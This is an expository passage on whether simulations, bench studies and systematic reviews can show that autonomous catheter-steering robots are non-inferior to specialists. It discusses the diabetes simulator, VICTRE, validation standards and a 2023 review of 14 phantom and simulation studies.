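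In the team's three comparisons with patients, the simulator reproduced how far insulin lowers glucose in children and adults, the glucose readings of children in a clinical study, and episodes of moderately low blood sugar that researchers had induced in adults.

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of insulin control software. In April, it allowed a human trial based only on simulated tests. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large group of virtual patients captures the differences between patients better than a small number of animals do. According to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, the simulator can run 24 hours of simulated treatment in under two seconds, so researchers can try extreme situations that would be dangerous in a person.

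The human trials went well. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports that, in a study carried out in 2008 and 2009, automatic control cut the number of night-time episodes of low blood sugar from 23 to 5 and raised time in the overnight target range from 64% to 78%. A later American trial randomised 168 people and treated them for six months. Those with automatic control spent 71% of the time in the target range, compared with 59% for those who had a pump and a sensor without it, a difference of almost three hours a day, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The FDA then approved a system that uses the Virginia team's technology, as MLO's *FDA approves UVA-developed artificial pancreas* reported.

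The simulator replaced animal testing in this sequence, but not testing in patients. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

They were right to be cautious, because the 2008 version of the simulator underestimated how often blood sugar would fall too low, the most immediate danger of an automatic insulin pump. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the developers corrected this in 2013 by changing how insulin acts at low glucose levels and adding glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Neither version had a daily rhythm, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version fixed this. Kovatchev and colleagues had known about the missing rhythm from the start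 but lacked the data to add it. Visentin's doctoral thesis notes that the underlying model came from measurements of 204 healthy people, which makes such gaps less surprising.

More simulated runs would not have exposed these errors, because every virtual patient had them. The simulator was still useful. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, cite a count of six control algorithms that have reached clinical practice since the FDA accepted the simulator. But to calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many algorithms did well in the simulator and then failed in people.

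### VICTRE

In VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation), FDA scientists simulated an entire clinical comparison, including the people who read the images. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from many angles into a stack of thin slices. A real trial had already compared the two for an FDA application. That trial took about four years; 326 women had both kinds of imaging, and 31 radiologists read the results.

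For the simulated trial, the team generated 2,986 virtual breasts of varying size and density. They inserted small masses and clusters of calcium specks into about two-thirds of them, calculated how X-rays would pass through them, and used 30 computer readers to evaluate the images. This took 1.75 years and about a third of the real trial's resources.

Both trials measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen case with a lesion more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

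| Measure | Simulated trial | Real trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUC with mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUC with tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Gain for masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Gain for calcifications | +0.027 | −0.047 |

The overall gains are similar, and the simulated gain lies well inside the real trial's 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.08. Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would have made much the same decision from the simulation.

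However, the agreement is weaker than it looks. The virtual lesions were split about evenly between masses and calcifications, while the real trial had about three masses for every calcified lesion. With the trial's mix, the simulated gain would have been about 0.074, close to the top of the trial's interval.

For calcifications, the virtual trial favored tomosynthesis, while the real trial favored mammography. The real trial had only 29 calcified lesions, so it does not establish that tomosynthesis is worse at finding them. But the trials' results differ by about 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.14), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Badano and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the virtual women kept perfectly still, which would make tiny specks look sharper, and because the real trial defined calcified lesions more broadly. Even so, they write that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly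 outperforms" mammography at detecting calcifications, which is too strong a claim when the only results from real patients in the comparison favor mammography.

This disagreement would change the result of a non-inferiority test. If the margin were 0.05, the simulated trial would show that tomosynthesis is no worse for calcifications, since its interval runs from about +0.02 to +0.03, but the real trial would not, because its interval extends down to about −0.11.

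The way the team built VICTRE also limits what the agreement can prove. They adjusted the virtual lesions until mammography performed about as well as in published studies. They did this without looking at the tomosynthesis results, so they could not tune the difference between the methods. But the real trial had ended before they ran theirs, so VICTRE is a replication rather than a forecast. A radiologist also has to search the whole image, but *In silico imaging clinical trials*, a later commentary, points out that VICTRE's computer readers knew each lesion's shape and location in advance and only had to decide whether it was there.

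Badano and colleagues want simulation to complement clinical trials and make them smaller, not replace them. In 2024, a trial with more than 100,000 patients was still comparing the two imaging methods.

### Simulated trials of implants

Other simulated trials come closer to catheter treatment. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, describe one that tested a flow diverter, a mesh tube that doctors place across an aneurysm (a bulge in a brain artery) so that blood in the bulge clots. The researchers modelled 82 sets of arteries from scans and simulated each at normal and high blood pressure, which gave 164 virtual patients. They counted treatment as a success if blood flow in the bulge slowed by more than 35%, and compared the results with those of three earlier clinical trials.

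This trial offers little support for catheter simulations because it began with the device already in place. It did not simulate navigation through the arteries, which an autonomous catheter must do correctly.

A simulation of two implanted defibrillators is more impressive. Its developers ran the devices' software on more than 11,000 simple heart models and matched the result of a real trial, which had contradicted the trial researchers' hypothesis. This shows that a simulation can be more accurate than experts' expectations. But the task was to classify electrical signals, which is much easier to simulate than a wire rubbing against a living artery.

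Simulation is sometimes accepted without a later trial. Engineers use it to predict how much a metal implant will heat up in an MRI scanner, because deliberately risking burns in people would be unethical. They solve well-established equations of physics and can check the implant's behaviour in a tank of salty gel. The case for relying on simulation is weaker for autonomous steering, because friction and tissue are hard to model and doctors can test the system in patients with a specialist ready to take over.

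### How a simulation earns credibility

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The FDA extended the standard's approach in guidance in 2023. Under both, a model is credible only for a particular context of use, which is the model's role in answering a stated question. For example, a catheter simulation might help show, alone or alongside animal tests, whether the software keeps the catheter's forces within a safe limit.

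Developers then assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the risk, the more rigorous the checks have to be. V&V 40 lists 23 factors for developers to grade in this way.

The checks fall into three groups. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, without bugs or excessive rounding. Pathmanathan and colleagues advise doing this for several virtual patients, because a calculation that is accurate in one person's anatomy may be inaccurate in another's. Validation compares the model's predictions with real data that its developers did not use to build it. Uncertainty quantification measures how much the result could change if inputs such as artery stiffness were somewhat different.

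A simulated trial is especially hard to validate because it may combine models of the patient, the device, the clinician and the clinical outcome, and a weakness in any of them can make the result unreliable. Pathmanathan and colleagues knew of no one who had validated a clinician model or a model that converts engineering results into clinical outcomes. A simulated comparison of a catheter robot with specialists would need both kinds of model.

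Matching the overall result of a real trial is not enough either, because errors in different parts of a simulation can cancel out. Pathmanathan and colleagues warn of getting the "right answer for the wrong reason" and want developers to validate the parts as well as the whole. They also note that virtual patients often vary less than real ones. A group of such patients may be good enough for planning a trial but not for replacing one.

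Recent legal changes have given simulation a larger role, mainly in drug development. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, passed in 2022, removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before trials in people and allowed computer models as an alternative. In January 2026, drug regulators from several regions adopted ICH M15, a shared guideline on modelling that includes an assessment of how far the proposed use of a model departs from normal regulatory practice. Balmus and colleagues point out that using virtual patients to answer a question that normally requires a clinical trial is a large departure by definition. They also note that the FDA's 2023 guidance gives no specific advice on how to create virtual patients or run a simulated trial.

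### The case for evidence of mechanisms

Some philosophers think that evidence hierarchies undervalue this kind of work in principle. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) defend a thesis that two of them, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, proposed earlier. The thesis is that researchers normally have to show both that a treatment and an outcome are correlated and that some mechanism connects them in order to establish that the treatment causes the outcome.

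One of their examples is the 1892 cholera outbreak in Hamburg. The neighbouring city of Altona lay downstream and received Hamburg's sewage, but it was nearly free of the disease. Unlike Hamburg, Altona filtered its water through sand. Critics remained unconvinced that filtering prevented cholera until bacterial counts before and after filtering supported Robert Koch's explanation that the sand removed the bacteria.

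A trial's result can also be hard to believe without a plausible mechanism. In one randomised trial, patients with bloodstream infections had shorter hospital stays if somebody prayed for them, even though the prayers came after the stays were over. Most people would attribute this to chance rather than accept that prayer can change the past, because of what they know about mechanisms.

The thesis gives simulation only limited support, because it requires both kinds of evidence. Clarke and colleagues' own account of anthrax illustrates this. Koch and Louis Pasteur had worked out a good deal about how the bacterium caused the disease, but their explanation was fully accepted only after an 1881 trial in which all 25 unvaccinated sheep died and 24 of the 25 vaccinated sheep stayed healthy. Autonomous catheters have not yet reached the stage of a comparable trial.

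Clarke and colleagues accept the main objection to the thesis, that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete. A mechanism may be too complex to work out its net effect, or a second mechanism may cancel the first. Exercise burns calories but also increases appetite, so we cannot tell from the mechanisms alone whether it makes people thinner. The drug dalcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and patients who took it had slightly less fatty build-up in their arteries. But investigators stopped a large trial of the drug in 2012 after finding no improvement in heart disease.

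This reply is particularly strong against claims of non-inferiority. A known mechanism can give good reason to think a treatment helps, but non-inferiority depends on how much it helps compared with the alternative. Clarke and colleagues themselves say that estimates of net effects usually have to come from studies of patients. A simulation calculates a net effect, but only from the mechanisms its developers knew about and included.

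### Combining virtual and real trials

Samei, Vancoillie and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary roles of virtual and real trials in medicine*, argue that virtual and real trials should improve each other. A simulation can help explain what happened to the participants in a real trial and explore what might happen to patients whom the trial left out. When the two disagree, researchers learn where the model needs correcting. Samei and colleagues would replace the fixed hierarchy with a judgement about whether each piece of evidence is adequate for its purpose.

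Several of them work at a centre for virtual imaging trials, and their article makes an argument without testing how often simulations are right. Still, adequacy for purpose is a sensible and fairly strict standard. A catheter simulation could be adequate for choosing which of two programs to test in a trial but inadequate for telling patients that the chosen program is as good as a specialist.

Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a statistical method for adding virtual patients to the real patients in a trial. Researchers run a real and a simulated trial in parallel and compare the results. The more closely the results agree, the more virtual patients the researchers may count, up to a limit fixed in advance. If the results differ too much, they may not count any.

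This could make a catheter trial smaller, but agreement between the simulator and the trial means little when the trial has few real patients. If a robot succeeded in 18 of its first 20 patients, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A simulator that predicted 75% and one that predicted 95% would both seem to agree with the data.

### What catheter simulations would need

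The diabetes simulator and VICTRE both addressed a narrow question. Their developers compared them with patient data, and each had a human trial before or after it. Catheter simulations usually address a narrow question too, but little patient data supports them. The King's College team, for example, had scans of only 15 sets of arteries. A useful virtual group would need many more, with arteries that move, vary in stiffness and contain clots. It would also need realistic errors in tracking the wire, just as the diabetes simulator includes faulty sensors.

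Researchers could validate such a simulator without letting software steer a wire inside a patient. Some doctors already treat patients using robots they control by hand, which could record every push and twist. Researchers could then repeat those movements in a virtual copy of the patient's arteries and check whether the virtual wire ended up where the real one did. They should include procedures in which the wire got stuck, and predict each outcome before seeing it.

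How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what it is used for. When researchers are deciding whether a first trial would be safe to start, the simulator mainly has to expose dangerous software. It can be wrong about the exact success rate, because the trial would involve few patients and a specialist would be watching and could take over. The diabetes simulator was useful in this way despite underestimating low blood sugar. Catheter simulations do not yet seem good enough even to replace animal tests, since the King's College simulation did not predict the software's failures on a phantom.

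A simulation can support a claim of non-inferiority only if the simulator's error is smaller than the non-inferiority margin. With 10,000 virtual runs and a success rate of 90%, chance adds an uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points either way. But if the simulator could be wrong by 10 points, the result cannot establish non-inferiority with a margin of 5 points, however many runs there are.

To find out whether the simulator is accurate to within 5 percentage points, researchers would have to compare its predictions with real results. At a success rate of 90%, that would take about 140 patients treated by the robot and about as many treated by the specialists. That would be enough patients for a small randomised trial, which would compare the robot with the specialists more directly. A well-validated simulator would be more useful after such a trial, for checking whether a software update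 has made the robot worse.

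## What a systematic review can conclude when there are no clinical trials

Reviewers have found no trial in patients that compares an autonomous catheter with a specialist. They can still summarize what the bench studies support, but they must word their conclusions carefully, because readers easily mistake a lack of evidence that a device works for evidence that it doesn't. The 2023 systematic review *Artificial intelligence in the autonomous navigation of endovascular interventions* covers 14 studies, none of which involved a patient.

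### The 2023 review

The reviewers, from King's College London and two German institutions, registered their plan in advance. They searched PubMed and IEEE Xplore, a database of engineering papers, for studies published by the end of January 2023 in which AI steered a catheter or guidewire through blood vessels. They excluded software that only planned a route and papers that had not been peer reviewed. They found 462 records, read 21 in full and kept 14. Karstensen, who checked the selection, had led one of the 14 studies, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

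The review is inconsistent about where researchers ran their tests. Its abstract lists 10 phantom studies and 4 simulations, but the text and main table list 11 phantom studies, 2 simulations and 1 experiment on a pig's liver. The second set is probably right, because the table lists each study by name. Three of the studies used simplified vessels that had a few forks and were not copied from real anatomy.

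The reviewers also rated each system's autonomy on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Seven systems were at level 3, where a person chooses the target and the machine goes there alone. Five were at level 2, with the robot moving the catheter while a person handled the guidewire. The other two were at level 1, under continuous supervision. Only half of the 14 studies compared the machine with manual operation.

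The review puts the whole field at technology readiness level 3. On NASA's nine-level scale of how mature a technology is, level 3 means that researchers have shown in experiments that an idea can work, and level 4 means that they have validated it in a laboratory. A machine in routine use, at level 9, could still be worse than a specialist, so a higher readiness level would not in itself support a claim of non-inferiority.

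### What "no high-level evidence" means

The review concludes that there is "no high-level evidence" that autonomous navigation is non-inferior or superior to manual procedures. It cites the Oxford levels but does not assign one to any of the 14 studies. Doing so would have changed little, since the Oxford table reserves Levels 1 to 4 for studies of people, but it would have made the conclusion clearer. "No high-level evidence" could mean that there were no randomised trials but some cohort studies or case series, when there was nothing above Level 5.

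The reviewers concluded that evidence was missing. Reviewers need a trial before they can call a robot inferior, or even call the result inconclusive. Nobody had compared these robots with specialists in patients, so the conclusion would have been the same whether the robots were better than specialists or dangerous.

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which researchers in China randomly assigned 350 children to have their eyes assessed with or without software for diagnosing childhood cataracts. The software diagnosed 87% of cases correctly, compared with 99% for senior consultants, so a review that includes this trial can say that the software was less accurate. The same software had scored 98% in a non-randomised test, and a reviewer who had only that result would have seen no sign that it was less accurate than consultants.

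Some wordings are acceptable when a review has found no studies in patients, and others are not.

| Wording | Acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no studies in patients up to January 2023" | Yes | It reports the result of the search and its date |
| "We do not know whether patients would do as well as with a specialist" | Yes | It says what is missing |
| "On one phantom, the system reached the target in 29 of 30 runs" | Yes | It gives the setting and the numbers |
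| "AI navigation has not been shown to be non-inferior" | Yes, with an explanation | Readers may take it to mean that a trial failed |
| "AI navigation is not non-inferior" | No | It implies that the AI is worse |
| "There is no evidence that AI can steer a catheter" | No | Phantom studies show that it can, in phantoms |
| "AI performs comparably to experts" | No | It leaves out that both were working on a phantom |
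| "AI navigation reduces procedure time" | No | Nobody has measured this in patients |

The 2023 review does not always follow these rules. Its abstract opens by stating that autonomous navigation "can decrease operation times" and increase access to treatment, but the main text concludes that benefits to patients are plausible and that no high-level evidence supports them. "Might" would have been better than "can" in the abstract's opening sentence, which is the one most people will read.

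Even a study with patients may be too small to show that a method is safe. If 20 patients have no complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 14%. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery*, a review from October 2026, says that a study of 20 patients established the safety of using a remote-controlled robot to widen narrowed leg arteries, because every procedure succeeded without a device-related complication. Hodson (2026), in *Robocath Completes Enrollment in First-In-Human Study of Next-Gen Robotic Platform*, quotes the lead investigator of another 20-patient study, on heart arteries, as saying that robotic assistance "can be safely and reliably applied". A doctor controlled the robot in both studies, so neither is evidence about autonomous steering.

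### Why the reviewers did not pool the results

Systematic reviewers often combine results in a meta-analysis, which gives an average effect and a narrower confidence interval. The 2023 reviewers judged that comparing their studies numerically would have limited value. The machines had followed different routes, and researchers had started and stopped the clock at different points. Some researchers counted a run as a success only if it finished within a time limit, while others set no limit. Success rates ranged from 30% in the pig's liver to 100% in a dry phantom, and an average of the two would not describe how any system performed on any route.

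An even more basic obstacle to pooling evidence on non-inferiority was that the review's results table gives a success rate for seven machines but none for manual operation, so no difference in success rates could be calculated. The table gives manual times for four studies, and the machine was faster in two and slower in two. Three studies reported no data on success, time or the length of the instrument's path.

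Standard routes and time limits would solve these problems, but pooling still would not turn bench results into evidence about patients. Suppose that ten laboratories each do 30 runs on comparable phantoms and the machines succeed in 90% of them, but the true success rate in patients is 75% because living arteries are harder. A single laboratory with 27 successes in 30 runs would report a 95% interval from about 73% to 98%, which happens to include the true rate for patients. Pooling all ten laboratories would narrow the interval to about 86% to 93%, which is more precise but more misleading because it excludes that rate.

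A short formula shows why. If b is the gap between the success rate on the bench (p) and the rate in patients, and n is the number of independent runs, the average squared error of the bench result as an estimate for patients is:

b² + p(1 − p) ÷ n

Only the second part shrinks as the number of runs grows. In the example, where b is 0.15 and p is 0.9, increasing the runs from 30 to 300 reduces the typical error only from 16.0 to 15.1 percentage points, although the confidence interval becomes less than a third as wide.

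A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between studies, would not correct an error that all the studies share, because it estimates how much the laboratories' results vary from one another. If none of the phantoms bleeds or contains a clot, every laboratory's results have the same error, and reviewers cannot detect it from the data.

A phantom can affect specialists and machines differently, so testing both on the same one might cancel out only some of the error it introduces. A specialist may lose the familiar feel of a wire against living tissue, while the machine may benefit from unusually clear images. Under GRADE, pooling phantom studies could remove the reason to lower the rating for imprecision, but not the reasons to lower it for indirectness.

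Engineers could still use pooled bench results, for example to learn whether one kind of software does better than another across many laboratories.

### Tools for judging risk of bias

The 2023 reviewers assessed each study with QUADAS-2, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The checklist covers how researchers chose the patients, whether the people reading the new test knew the true diagnosis, whether the reference standard was likely to be right, and whether all the patients went through the study in the same way. These criteria suit mammogram software but not a catheter robot, which doesn't diagnose anything and so produces no test result to check against the truth.

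The reviewers rated all 14 studies "high or unclear" on every part of the checklist, for both risk of bias and applicability. They explain that studies without patients could not have clear rules for selecting patients, a reference standard or an index test (the test under study). The ratings were therefore close to automatic, and they don't help a reader decide whether to trust the pig-liver experiment, which used real X-ray images, more than an experiment with a camera above a flat plastic model. "Unclear" means only that the reviewers could not tell, so combining it with "high" makes the studies look worse than the assessment showed.

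The review also uses "reference standard" in several senses. In QUADAS-2 the term has its usual diagnostic meaning. Elsewhere it means either a comparator (an expert steering by hand) or a benchmark (a standard test that every laboratory could use). The abstract says that all the studies lacked reference standards. This is true of benchmarks, but half the studies did have some kind of manual comparator.

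Newer tools do not fill the gap. PROBAST+AI updates PROBAST, a 2019 tool for assessing prediction models. The University of Oxford describes these as models that estimate an individual's probability of a health outcome, and says the update adds more detailed criteria on data quality, fairness and performance in real clinics. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review that used the tool, describes it as having 16 questions about how researchers developed a model, 18 about how they evaluated it, and six items on whether the model applies to the reviewers' question. The questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

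PROBAST+AI would suit software that predicts which stroke patients will bleed after thrombectomy, but not software that decides how far to twist a wire, because that software makes no such prediction about a patient. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review of software that looks for signs of illness in people's voices, applied PROBAST+AI only to models that estimate health outcomes and treated other studies as unsuitable for it. A review of catheter robots would have to do the same, which would leave almost no studies to assess with PROBAST+AI.

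Even a suitable tool for assessing bias can end up measuring how thoroughly researchers reported their work. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of software that predicts a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the older PROBAST because many of its studies predated the AI version and did not report the details needed to apply it. The reviewers expected that a full assessment would be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". The "high or unclear" ratings of the catheter studies have much the same weakness.

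A better checklist for bench studies of steering would cover whether the software had trained on the test anatomy, how many different anatomies the researchers used, whether the experts had their usual instruments, and whether the researchers fixed the time limit in advance and reported every run. A study could do well on all of these and still be very indirect evidence about patients. Reviewers should report risk of bias and indirectness separately, because a laboratory can reduce bias by running a better experiment, but it would still be testing on a phantom rather than a patient.

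### Two reviews with earlier searches

Nagendran and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2019 that compared deep learning, the kind of AI behind most image-reading software, with expert clinicians. They found 81 non-randomised studies. Unlike the catheter studies, these used images from patients, but their conclusions were often too strong. In 61 of the 81 abstracts, the researchers wrote that the AI was at least comparable to clinicians, yet only nine studies were prospective, and only six of those tested the software in a working clinic. The median number of experts compared with the AI was four, and 58 of the 81 studies had a high risk of bias.

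Only 31 of the 81 papers included a call for prospective studies or further trials in the discussion section. None of the 23 abstracts that described the AI as superior mentioned the need for prospective trials. Researchers wrote in seven papers that doctors could start using the software, but they had tested it prospectively in a real clinic in only two of the seven. One paper based on stored images included a web address where patients could upload their own eye scans.

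Nagendran and colleagues decided in advance not to pool the results, because they expected the specialties and outcomes to differ too much. Their review is still informative, because it compares what researchers claimed with how they had tested it. It shows that readers had little reason to rely on the 61 claims, though not that the claims were false, since a biased study can produce a correct result. The reviewers reasonably asked researchers to temper their conclusions.

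A scoping review of AI used during robotic surgery covers work closer to catheter steering. A scoping review maps the research on a subject and usually doesn't try to establish whether a treatment works. The reviewers searched for studies from January 2010 to May 2022 and included 129, none in patients. Simulations or inorganic material such as plastic were used in 116 (90%), tissue outside the body in nine, and living pigs in four.

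These reviewers sorted the studies by IDEAL stage, which worked better than QUADAS-2 did in the catheter review. All 129 studies were at stage 0, before the first patient, so the result does not read as a list of failures. On the autonomy scale used in both reviews, two of the 129 systems (2%) reached level 3, compared with half of the 14 catheter systems. By this measure, catheter research was well ahead of robotic surgery in autonomy, but it was no further along in testing, and none of the 14 catheter studies used a living animal.

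### Evidence since the 2023 review

By December 2026, researchers had tested autonomous steering in living animals but had not yet published a comparison with specialists in patients. The October 2026 review of AI in vascular surgery comes closest to an update, but it is a narrative review based on a Google Scholar search that ran to September 2026, so it is less thorough than a systematic review and may have missed studies. According to the review, most work on autonomous navigation is still preclinical, and preclinical tests "do not establish clinical safety or readiness".

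In the most realistic of the newer experiments, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *AI-Driven Robotic PCI*) tested a system for the heart's arteries in three healthy pigs. The software first built a moving map of the arteries from X-ray images taken with contrast dye. It then followed the wire on ordinary X-ray images, which don't show the arteries, and sent commands to a robot while physicians supervised. The team had earlier used other pigs to refine the system.

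The researchers divided the test into 34 episodes, such as reaching a target in a side branch or backing out of a wrong one. Physicians judged whether each command was correct. The share of correct commands ranged from 83.6% to 95.6% across episode types. When the wire entered a small branch that was missing from the map, 13.3% of commands were unsafe, meaning they were likely to make the situation worse. In the other episode types, the figure was below 1%.

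This experiment removes some of the doubts about phantoms, because the pigs' hearts were beating and the X-ray images were real. But it provides almost no evidence on non-inferiority, because nobody steered by hand for comparison and the pigs' arteries were healthy. The physicians' opinions also defined the correct command, so the software could match them but never do better. A high score shows agreement with physicians, which would lead to equally good results for patients only if the few disagreements were harmless. Liu and colleagues write that they aimed to establish feasibility, not to prove superiority or any advantage over manual operation.

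Robertshaw, Boels and colleagues wrote in *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation* (August 2026) that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested autonomous navigation for thrombectomy in a living animal or person. Their study fixes two weaknesses of earlier bench work. They trained software on 30 sets of arteries and tested it on ten others. It succeeded in 90% of simulated runs, but only 60% on the difficult turn into the left neck artery. They then tested it under X-ray on a phantom of a stroke patient's arteries that it had not trained on.

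Robertshaw and colleagues also gave the software extra training in a simulation of that patient's arteries. This took about 107 minutes, which could fit within a patient's transfer between hospitals, but that excludes the time needed to build the simulation from a scan. After the extra training, the wire covered 80% of the distance to the target on average in failed runs on the phantom, up from 63%.

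There were still only five runs on each stretch of the route. The anatomies also varied less than you would expect from their number, because the researchers joined 40 different neck scans to one body scan, which they stretched to fit. They compared their software with other software, not with clinicians. An updated review might reasonably raise the field to technology readiness level 4, but it would have to reach the same conclusion about non-inferiority.

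New methods also still start in simulation. *A Prior Knowledge-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation Training* (2026) describes a method that uses knowledge of the anatomy to give the software better feedback while it learns, and reports comparisons in SOFA, a widely used physics simulator. A review that measured progress by the number of papers could therefore conclude that the evidence was growing quickly even though there was no new evidence about patients.

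### Whether such reviews discourage useful technology

Developers may object that a conclusion of "no high-level evidence" harms patients in the long run. Funders and hospital managers may read it as a verdict on the technology and put their money elsewhere. Without money there will be no trial, the next review will reach the same conclusion, and people who live far from a specialist will still miss out on thrombectomy. The objection has some force, because a young technology always lacks trials and a reviewer who says only this tells its developers nothing new.

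The review does not seem to have put funders off. In August 2026, three years after it was published, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, awarded Siemens Healthineers up to $31.1 million over five years to develop robots that perform thrombectomy without direct human input, as Hodson reports. IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026) describes a similar ARPA-H award to Philips. We can't know what would have happened without the review, but funders who specialise in early research evidently do not need proof of non-inferiority before they invest. Siemens Healthineers says its system is still under development and not for sale.

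If a review concluded more vaguely that AI steers as well as experts, a hospital might buy a robot too early, and specialists who believed the claim might refuse to randomise patients.

Without clinical trials, a review can still say what developers should do next. The 2023 review recommends standard tests at each stage, from simulation to tissue, with separate ones for the heart and the brain. It gives the example of ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled photographs that let researchers compare image-recognition programs directly. A shared benchmark is a good idea, but developers might tune their software to a public set of arteries until it did well only on those. The organisers of a catheter benchmark would need to keep some anatomies secret and replace them from time to time.

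The review also calls for minimum reporting standards. If every paper reported the route, the time limit, the number of runs and how experts performed with their normal equipment, later reviewers could at least compare the bench studies with one another. This request has already had some effect, as the 2026 position statement by Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues supplies part of what the review found missing by setting out expert agreement on what to measure in simulations, phantoms and living bodies.

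The review is less helpful on when to begin trials in people. It says that researchers must first demonstrate that the technology "can reliably provide benefits over currently available treatments". Taken literally, this is impossible, because only a study in patients can show such a benefit. The requirement also sets the wrong standard for a machine that only has to be no worse than a specialist. Before a first trial, researchers need a specialist who can take over and good reason to think that the machine will not expose patients to unacceptable risk. The review itself suggests starting with a system that steers only from the puncture to the target while an operator stands ready to stop it.
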